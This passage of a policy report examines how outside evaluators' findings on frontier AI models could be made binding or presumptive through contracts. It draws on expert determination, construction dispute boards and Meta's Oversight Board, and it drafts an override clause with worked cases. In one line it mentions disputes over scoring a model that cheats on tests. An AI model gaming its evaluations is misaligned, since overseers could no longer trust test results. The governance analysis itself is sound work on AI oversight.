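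The developer's own judgement relies on the same poor measurements, so poor measurement doesn't justify giving the developer the final word. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is a good reason not to let a single score stop a launch automatically, but a weaker reason to let a developer ignore a conclusion based on several kinds of evidence. Anyone who defends advisory findings as a temporary measure should say when they would end, for example once different evaluators testing the same model reliably agree. Otherwise developers could call measurement immature indefinitely, since each new generation of models could outgrow the existing tests.

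## Binding findings and the contracts that create them

A developer can't bind itself to an outsider's findings just by promising to obey them. Anthropic, for example, can rewrite its safety framework at any time, so a promise in it lasts only as long as the company wants. To make the findings binding, a developer needs an agreement that it can't change alone and that someone else has the right to enforce. Other businesses already make such agreements, mostly about money.

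### Expert determination

Companies that expect a technical dispute often agree in advance to let an expert settle it. When Co-operative Energy bought a business from Flowgroup, the contract made the expert's decision "final and binding in the absence of manifest error" or fraud, according to National Law Review's *English Court Clarifies Grounds for Challenge to Expert Determinations*. A decision containing a manifest error would go back to the expert for correction.

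English courts read this exception narrowly. The accountancy firm Menzies quotes their test that an error must be so obvious "as to admit of no difference of opinion". It also quotes the UK Supreme Court's warning that an arguable error isn't enough, even if the complaint later proves correct.

A dispute over West Ham United's stadium shows how reluctant senior judges are to interfere with an expert's decision. An expert decided that the football club's parent company owed the stadium's owner £3.6 million. In 2025 a High Court judge found manifest errors and ordered the owner to repay the money, according to Bird & Bird's *Victory for West Ham*. One alleged error was that the expert treated a share purchase and a call option as a single transaction. CMS's *Court of Appeal confirms test for “manifest error” in football expert determination* reports that three appeal judges unanimously restored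 the expert's decision in February 2026. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* adds that the decision stood even though the court might have read the contract differently. The expert signed it in February 2023, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP* (2025), so it took three years to confirm that the decision was final.

Under such a clause, the evaluator's finding in the hypothetical biological-weapons case would stand, because the developer's complaint about the instructor is arguable. If the evaluator had accidentally swapped the volunteers' results with the control group's, the finding would go back for correction.

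Either party to the contract can ask a court to enforce the expert's decision. The parties normally appoint the expert together for a single dispute, so neither can dismiss an expert who seems likely to rule against it. Most determinations are private and only the contested ones reach the courts, so it is hard to know how often the losing party pays without a challenge.

A party may also try to avoid the expert altogether. In *Dandara South East Limited v Medway Preservation Limited*, one company sued for the return of an £867,500 deposit. The other side asked the court to halt the claim because the contract sent disputes to an expert, who had 30 working days to decide.

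Courts enforce these clauses as written and don't add a requirement that the certifier be independent if the parties left it out. Under the retailer Blacks' lease, the landlord certified the annual service charge. According to Morgan Lewis (2023), Blacks had previously paid £55,000, but the charge in the landlord's 2019 certificate was £400,000. The Supreme Court held that Blacks had to pay first and could dispute its underlying liability afterwards, even though the landlord had certified its own bill.

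An AI developer's contract with its evaluator would lack the opposing party that makes expert determination work. The stadium's owner had £3.6 million at stake and was willing to fight for it. An evaluator loses little money if a developer launches a model despite a binding finding, so a court might award it little in damages. The evaluator may also be reluctant to sue the company that gives it access to models. The contract would need to let someone with a stronger interest enforce the finding, and to provide for a court order stopping the launch.

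### Construction dispute boards

Large building projects can't stop for years while the parties settle a dispute. The standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, therefore provide for a dispute board whose decisions take effect at once, though arbitrators can later reverse them.

Under the 2017 edition, the employer (the client paying for the project) and the contractor appoint the board jointly. According to *FIDIC Red Book*, a legal commentary, they must do so within 28 days of the contractor receiving the letter of acceptance, unless the contract sets another date. A party that disagrees with a decision can give notice of dissatisfaction and then go to arbitration. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says that both parties must comply promptly with the decision even if one has given notice. If neither has, any money the board awards is due immediately.

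A party that doesn't object in time loses the right to object. Wolters Kluwer describes a contractor that gave no notice of dissatisfaction with its board's first decision. In 2017 an arbitrator refused to reopen the matter.

FIDIC's experience also shows that calling a decision "binding" achieves little without a quick way to enforce it. *Construction Arbitration and Alternative Dispute Resolution* warns that an employer could otherwise "wantonly disregard" a decision. The 1999 edition of FIDIC's contracts didn't make clear how to enforce a decision that the loser was still disputing. In 2008 a dispute board ordered Indonesia's state gas company to pay a contractor about $17 million, but the Singapore courts didn't finally uphold the contractor's right to immediate payment until 2015. Under the 2017 edition, the winner can take a refusal to comply straight to arbitration.

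Courts sometimes enforce a board's decisions more quickly, without a full trial. One did so in a case listed by Howard Kennedy (2024), because the losing party had given notice of dissatisfaction but never started an arbitration. Such cases show that some losing parties refuse to comply, but not how many, since nobody sues a party that has paid.

Neither the employer nor the contractor can dismiss a board member alone, but a party may avoid the board if it hasn't been set up yet. Fenwick Elliott's *FIDIC Dispute Adjudication Boards* quotes an English judge who held in 2013 that a dispute could go directly to arbitration because nobody had appointed a board. An AI developer could likewise delay choosing its evaluator until after a launch, unless the contract named someone else to appoint one.

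### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has bound itself to an outside body's rulings, even though the arrangement has no opposing party such as a landlord or a contractor. Its Oversight Board, founded in 2020, reviews whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta must carry out each decision unless doing so could break the law.

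The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give Meta seven days to act on a board decision. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The board's policy recommendations don't bind Meta, which only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The board can therefore overrule Meta's decision on a post but can't change the rule Meta applied to it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration. The board criticised Meta that April for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, but it couldn't reverse the changes. An AI developer with a similar agreement could obey every finding about its models and still rewrite the capability threshold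 for its next model.

It is also unclear who could make Meta obey. The charter specifies no remedy if the company refuses. In an earlier amendment to the trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta said only that its platforms "intend to follow" individual decisions.

The board's money sits in an irrevocable Delaware trust, and the board publishes the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025). Beneficiaries can normally sue trustees who mismanage a trust, and courts historically refused to allow most trusts without beneficiaries because nobody could enforce them (Business Law Today, 2019). Delaware, however, permits trusts set up for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries. The trust protects the board's money, but it doesn't give a user who wins a case an obvious way to sue Meta.

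The members' positions are more secure. Meta selects the trustees, but the trustees can remove a member only for breaching the code of conduct, not for a decision about content. Meta can amend its own part of the bylaws if it consults the board and the trust's managers consent. If the change would take away one of the board's powers, two-thirds of the members must also agree.

Meta states that it has implemented all the board's binding decisions and most of its recommendations. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* gives the share of recommendations implemented as 75% of more than 300. Restoring or deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, so its record on binding decisions is weak evidence that a company would obey a finding that kept its best model off the market.

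Meta's main power over the Oversight Board is its control of future funding. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding, was referring fewer cases to it, and might stop paying after 2028. In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced new money to secure its work through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. CNA reports that Meta added $13 million, whereas in 2024 it had committed at least $30 million a year for three years.

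Meta can't take back what it has already paid into the trust, so it can't immediately punish the board for an unwelcome decision. But a board that expects to need more money in two years has a reason to avoid displeasing Meta. Some members also want to advise generative AI companies, which might reduce the board's dependence on Meta. According to Quartz (2026), this would require changes to the board's legal documents, and it isn't clear that Meta would allow it.

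### A supervisor with authority to stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose placing a supervisor inside each leading AI developer. Like METR's team at Anthropic, the supervisor would have an employee's access, but it would also have independent funding and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions. They suggest three:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
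- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

The supervisor would take a concern first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by the independent body. A draft outline for that body caps each contributor's share of its funding at 20%.

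Rosenbacke and colleagues think an evaluator who can only publish findings is too weak, partly because audits come after the training run. If the decision can't be reversed, even a correct and widely read report may come too late. They also argue that a warning has little force if its recipient knows no order will follow. A bank takes its supervisor's questions seriously because the supervisor can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend.

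The timing argument is the stronger of the two. METR's November review of Anthropic's July models was well informed and hard to ignore, but it could not have affected whether Anthropic built them. The banking comparison is more ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges. Switzerland's financial regulator had extensive powers and worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper therefore recommends that the supervisor record its decisions not to act, so others can review them.

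Under the plan, only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop, but it would be poorly placed to decide whether an instructor had spoiled a biology trial. Under the draft outline, the body would not evaluate models or certify safety. It would judge whether companies had properly explained who controls their decisions. Its five to seven members might include one AI safety researcher, alongside people from fields such as law and investment.

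The paper also refers to overriding the supervisor's powers without settling who could do so. If the developer could, a stop would be presumptive rather than binding.

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't ask developers to accept any of this yet. They first want each company to publish who can stop what, with the contract, and eventually a law, to come later. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

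### Objections to binding force

Evaluators make mistakes, and a binding finding can turn a mistake into a needless pause. The earlier numerical example suggests that a wrong pause usually does society far less harm than a wrong launch, but a developer still needs some way to correct a wrong pause. An exception for manifest error wouldn't help much, because in the hard disagreements, such as how to score a model that cheats, neither side is obviously wrong.

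The dispute-board model fits better. The developer would comply at once and then put its case to arbitrators who could lift the stop. This order works because a developer can release a paused model later, but nobody can undo an attack that a released model made possible. The remedy is still incomplete, because arbitrators can order a refund after a construction dispute but can't give a developer back the six weeks it lost to a rival. The appeal would therefore have to be fast.

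Critics can also object that the evaluator is unelected. The EU court in Pfizer's case gave much the same reason for leaving the final word with institutions that answer to a parliament. But the developer is unelected too, so moving a decision from one private organisation to another takes no power from voters. The developer would restrict only its own freedom, and legislators could still overrule both organisations.

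This objection becomes more serious as more companies sign. A supervisor that could stop every leading developer's training runs would be regulating an industry without answering to the public. Giving the supervisor only a few listed powers and having it publish its reasons would limit the problem, but only a statute could give it a public mandate.

Directors' duties raise a legal difficulty that Rosenbacke and colleagues don't discuss. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware courts have sometimes struck down agreements that restricted a board's power over fundamental matters. Shareholders might argue that directors can't let an outsider decide whether the company's main product goes on sale.

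But companies routinely sign contracts that limit their later choices, such as loans that forbid them to sell certain assets, and directors exercise their judgement when they sign. Both developers are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects. A stop limited to a few actions for a fixed term would be much easier to defend than an open-ended veto. The safest course may be to put the stop in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, because Delaware law lets that document assign some of the board's powers to others.

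A developer that dislikes a ruling may try to change or end the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", since a company facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Meta's arrangement suggests partial remedies. The developer could put several years' funding into an irrevocable trust in advance, and any reduction in the evaluator's powers could require the consent of someone who doesn't depend on the developer. The contract could require long notice and keep the old terms in force for any model already under review.

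Rosenbacke and colleagues would add pressure from investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers, who could make supervision a condition of their own contracts. A developer that left supervision would breach its agreements with companies that have money at stake and strong reason to sue. Those companies would be the opposing party that a contract with an evaluator lacks. The contracts still wouldn't stop a developer that was willing to accept the consequences of leaving.

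Finally, a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to rivals that haven't signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as some treaties do. They point to the New York clearing house, which, before the United States had a central bank, examined its member banks and could suspend or expel those that failed. But the banks relied on the clearing house to settle payments with one another, and AI developers don't need to belong to any comparable group. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also break competition law unless a government approved it.

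Going first also does not reliably persuade others to follow. In May 2026, about six years after the Oversight Board was founded, Carozza wrote that other companies had not yet embraced the same level of scrutiny. A developer worried that rivals won't follow could bind itself to add safeguards rather than to pause. In the hypothetical case, the stronger filters and tighter security would delay the launch but not prevent it, and they would make that model safer even if no rival signed.

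## Designing a presumptive finding that can be overridden only for stated reasons

Under a presumptive finding, a developer can still act on what it knows about its own model, but it can't launch just because waiting is expensive. If the override procedure were badly drafted, the developer would be about as free to launch as it is under an advisory finding.

### What auditing proposals say about acting on a finding

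*Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for outside audits of AI developers, covers most of what should happen before an auditor reaches a conclusion. Auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. The company can correct factual errors in the draft and respond to preliminary conclusions, and where appropriate the final record includes its objections and the auditors' answers. Remaining disagreements go to a process such as arbitration, which mustn't delay the audit much. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw "adverse inferences".

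The plan covers what happens after an audit in much less detail. Auditors recommend fixes and the company's board receives the full report, but none of the plan's eight design principles requires a developer to act on a finding or explain why it won't. A developer could therefore pay for an excellent audit and launch without fixing the problems it found. Pressure to act would have to come from customers, insurers, government buyers and perhaps later regulation.

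*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes attaching consequences to a different finding, whether the staff responsible for a piece of AI research understand what their AI systems produced. Independent auditors would question the staff, who would have to answer without AI help. If the team failed, the developer would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verified that the team had fixed the problem. A senior executive would be responsible for getting it fixed by a deadline.

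The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues in the meantime. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so the team can't use the appeal to catch up on what it should have known then. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work pauses as if the team had failed, so the team gains nothing by stalling.

These rules would suit capability thresholds too, but they leave gaps. A team may appeal any findings it disagrees with, on any grounds. That matters little when the question is whether some engineers understood their own code, but a developer appealing a threshold finding could argue about revenue or rivals. The review board might also be an internal team at the developer, in which case the developer would be deciding its own appeal.

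Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would go further. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and regulators to be able to block a release, or even internal training, if they consider the risk unacceptable. Until a legislature passes such a law, a developer and its evaluator would have to write the consequences of a finding into their contract.

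### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration with invented time limits and has not been tested as legal text. It fits the hypothetical biological-weapons case, in which the evaluator reports on 1 June and the developer plans to launch on 1 July.

> Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator sign the question the test will answer, the result that counts as a crossing, and the version of the safety framework that applies. If the evaluator finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer may not release it or extend its use without the safeguards the framework requires. This hold begins when the evaluator delivers the finding. It also begins if the evaluator cannot rule out a crossing and either puts its probability at 5% or more or did not receive the promised access and time. Only the board may override a finding, and only because the test had a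 fault that could have changed the result, because new evidence contradicts the finding, or because the evaluator answered a question other than the signed one. The board's evidence must match the scientific standard of the finding and show that the model is clearly below the threshold. The developer must register any further test with the evaluator before running it, and disclose every result. A director named in this contract must sign the override within 20 days of the finding, and the developer publishes it the same day. The developer may remove only customer data, legally privileged material, and details that would help someone build a weapon or copy the model. The evaluator and a reviewer named in this contract receive the full text. The evaluator publishes a reply within five days, and the reviewer then has five days to decide whether the override meets these conditions. If the reviewer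 misses the deadline, a named substitute has five more days. The hold continues until the override is confirmed. If the developer changes its reason or its main evidence, or claims to meet the framework with safeguards the evaluator has not examined, it must return to the evaluator, who has ten days to examine the new basis, and the hold continues. The developer may hold back a model or add safeguards whatever the evaluator finds.

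### What each part prevents

If both sides sign the question in advance, neither can choose a different one after seeing the answer. In the hypothetical case, the question might be whether at least a quarter of volunteers without laboratory experience can complete the harmless procedure with the model's help. Without the duty to return to the evaluator, a developer could accept the finding but launch on a ground the experts never considered, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab.

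The automatic hold means a developer gains nothing by prolonging a dispute, but it is tolerable only if disputes are short. Mathur reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. The clause limits a dispute to 30 days unless the reviewer is late or the developer changes its case, so a sound override need not delay the 1 July launch.

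Naming the person who signs makes it clear who made the decision. Few companies have an obvious candidate. In Stelling and colleagues' grading of safety frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. The clause gives the decision to the board because the chief executive has often promised customers and investors a launch date. Directors also have an interest in the launch, but at least one of them must sign the stated reasons.

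The permitted reasons all concern whether the finding is right, so revenue, the launch date and the model's benefits aren't on the list. Some of these are serious considerations, but they bear on how to treat a dangerous model, which the developer settled when it wrote its framework. If the developer now thinks the framework is too strict, it can change the framework before the next test. A closed list will occasionally exclude a good reason that nobody foresaw. The developer can then try to persuade the evaluator, who is always free to withdraw the finding.

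The level of evidence required to override a finding is easy to set too low. Lawyers might choose the usual civil standard, which would require the developer to show that the finding is more likely wrong than right. In the earlier numerical example, a flagged model had only a 19% chance of having crossed the threshold, so the developer could overturn every positive finding without producing any evidence. But society wanted a pause whenever the chance was above 2%. Lowering the chance from 19% to 2% would require new evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if the model was below the threshold as if it was above.

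Discrediting the test may not be enough to lift a hold. If the test is worthless, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold returns to the 5% that everyone assumed at the start, which is still too high. The developer therefore has to show that the model is below the threshold, usually with a better test. This standard would be too demanding for a model that almost certainly hadn't crossed. At a starting chance of 0.5%, a worthless test would leave no reason for a hold, so the parties could agree on a lower standard for such models.

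Publishing the reasons for an override exposes boilerplate like the statements companies write under governance codes. A reason can also be specific but mistaken, and the evaluator's reply helps readers who couldn't spot the mistake themselves. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report showed how useful such a reply can be. The limits on redaction are partly based on METR's current terms at Anthropic, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes them.

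Neither the developer nor the evaluator can fairly judge an override, because the developer wants to launch and the evaluator would have to admit a mistake. A reviewer therefore checks only whether the reason is on the list, whether the evidence is good enough and whether the developer followed the procedure, much as a court reviews an agency's decision. A reviewer who could reweigh all the risks would be making the decision in the board's place.

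Even this limited check brings the clause close to a binding finding with a right of appeal, and some developers will refuse it for that reason. In a weaker version, the override would take effect at once and the reviewer would examine it later. But by then the model would be on sale, and withdrawing it might come too late.

### Findings of "cannot rule out" and findings that clear a model

In November, METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research by July, which left the question open. Zinner adds that most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models hadn't crossed it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence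 interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is a doubling, so the estimate is consistent with either view.

If every inconclusive finding counted as crossing the capability threshold, any doubt would stop a launch, and some doubt always remains because no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. If none did, a developer would benefit from giving its evaluator too little time or access to reach a firm conclusion.

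The clause therefore treats the two sources of doubt differently. If the developer caused the doubt by breaking its promises on access, the hold begins automatically. SecureBio got less time to test Astra than OpenAI had promised, so under this clause a "cannot rule out" finding from SecureBio would have stopped the release. If the evaluator had everything it needed and is still unsure, it has to say how unsure it is. A 5% trigger is debatable, and evaluators can't reliably distinguish 4% from 6%, but the developer learns more from a rough number than from the word "plausible".

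To override such a finding, the developer needs evidence that reduces the doubt, such as a harder test that the model clearly fails. It can't reply that nobody has proved the model crossed the threshold, because the evaluator never claimed to have proved that.

A finding that clears the model doesn't trigger a hold, but it shouldn't last indefinitely. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. A developer that trains a model further after it has been cleared may be launching a version that nobody has tested.

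The developer can hold back a cleared model without anyone's permission. It may know about a danger the evaluator wasn't asked to assess, and if it is being too cautious, it can launch later. Requiring it to justify caution would only discourage caution. A rule that required evidence of danger would have made Anthropic's six-week delay harder, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

### Three overrides, day by day

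In all three invented cases below, the evaluator reports on 1 June that 9 of 20 volunteers completed the procedure with the model's help, while none of the 20 in the control group did. That is well above a quarter, so the hold begins the same day.

| Step | The test was faulty | A competitor has caught up | The definition has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the override | 4 June: recordings show that the instructor corrected mistakes by seven of the nine successful volunteers. 5 June: the developer registers a repeat trial at another laboratory, without an instructor. 17 June: none of 20 new volunteers finishes. | 8 June: a rival releases an equally capable model with ordinary safeguards. | 10 June: the developer publishes a revised framework. A model now crosses only if it can guide a novice through every stage of making a weapon. |
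| The board overrides | 19 June | 12 June: it argues that holding back no longer protects anyone. | 15 June: it argues that the model is below the new threshold. |
| The evaluator replies | 23 June: it accepts the repeat trial. | 15 June: the rival's release doesn't change the trial's result. | 19 June: it has never tested the model against the new definition. |
| The reviewer decides | 27 June: confirms the override | 17 June: rejects the override | 22 June: rejects the override |
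| 1 July | The model launches with ordinary safeguards. | The hold continues until the developer adds the stronger safeguards. | The hold continues while the evaluator plans a new trial. |

The repeat trial justifies the first override. The recordings alone would not have been enough, because anywhere from two to nine of the original volunteers might have finished without the instructor, and the signed limit was five. If a quarter of all novices could complete the procedure with the model's help, the chance that none of 20 would succeed would be about 0.3%. The reviewer would still want to know that the second laboratory had recruited similar volunteers and given them as much time.

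The competitor's release doesn't justify an override because it isn't one of the permitted reasons. The board may be right that holding back now prevents little harm, but a developer can nearly always point to a rival, and its own launch then gives the next company the same reason to release. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

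Competition affects even companies that want to slow down. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the gap as a sign of the pressure that investors and rivals put on AI developers.

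A developer that thinks competitors' models should affect its safeguards can say so in its framework before the test. It could specify, for example, which lighter safeguards are enough once an equally capable model is freely available. The evaluator could then check whether such a model was available, and the developer wouldn't have to dispute a finding it knew to be correct.

The new definition fails because the parties had signed the old one, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide why the developer changed it. Many revisions are honest attempts to fix a bad definition, and some companies announce them. Anthropic, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons near the start of its August 2026 risk report.

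Some departures from earlier commitments are hard to spot. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first third-level model without keeping that promise in full. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed out that it had since published capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning signs it had also promised. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but didn't flag it in the main version history.

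If the new definition is better, the developer loses only time. It can ask the evaluator to test the model against that definition, and a clear result would end the hold. Installing the stronger filters might be quicker.

### Reasons written to order

Once companies know which reasons are allowed, their lawyers will write overrides to match. After losing on 17 June, the board in the second case could stop mentioning the rival and hire a biologist to find fault with the trial. No clause can prevent this, and it isn't always bad. If the biologist finds a real fault and a fair repeat of the trial clears the model, the original finding was wrong, whatever the board's motive.

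The greater danger is that the developer keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one repeat trial. If the developer secretly runs five independent trials, there is a 41% chance that at least one clears the model, and the developer could publish only that one. The clause therefore requires the developer to register each trial beforehand and disclose every result. Employees could still secretly break the rule, so it works best when the evaluator can see the company's internal records, as METR now can at Anthropic.

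### Secrets that prevent publication

A biologist's explanation of why a trial went wrong could teach a reader how to do the procedure properly. Explanations can also expose commercial secrets, a problem that arose when Anthropic made redactions to METR's work on automated research.

The clause gives the evaluator and the reviewer the full text, so the reviewer can tell the public whether the redacted passages support the override. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disputes over redactions to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

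Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer, which is a real loss but a smaller one than they face now. No outside reviewer has to vouch for the evidence behind Anthropic's November declaration on automated research. Zinner notes that some of the forecasts behind it remain secret, and that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

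### Emergencies

Thirty days could be far too long if defenders urgently needed the model, for instance to find the flaw behind a spreading cyberattack. The parties could add an exception for such emergencies. A government authority would have to request the model in writing, the developer would supply it only to named defenders, and the permission would expire after perhaps seven days unless the reviewer renewed it. The developer shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself, since falling behind a rival can feel like an emergency. Governments may also exaggerate threats, especially from foreign competitors, so the exception should cover only a few users for a short time and never a public launch.

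An emergency, such as criminals already misusing a model, can also require a hold before the evaluator has a complete finding. The evaluator could start a hold of a few days based on preliminary evidence, and the hold would lapse if the evaluator didn't deliver a finding in that time.

### A reviewer nobody can agree on

The reviewer needs to understand the evidence and have no stake in the result. Few people qualify, and AI audits may face the same shortage. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

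Choosing the reviewer before the test helps, because neither side yet knows whether it will want a strict or a lenient one, so both have reason to accept someone fair. The contract should also name an outside body to appoint a reviewer if the two sides can't agree, as some construction contracts do. Without such a body, the developer could block the appointment in the hope of escaping review, or the evaluator could block it to protect its finding. The developer has more reason to agree on a reviewer, because under the clause an override has no effect until a reviewer confirms it.

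The reviewer could be a retired judge or an experienced drug regulator, who would decide whether a reason is on the list and hire a specialist to check the trial. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that even its most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and reading one override and one reply should take far less work.
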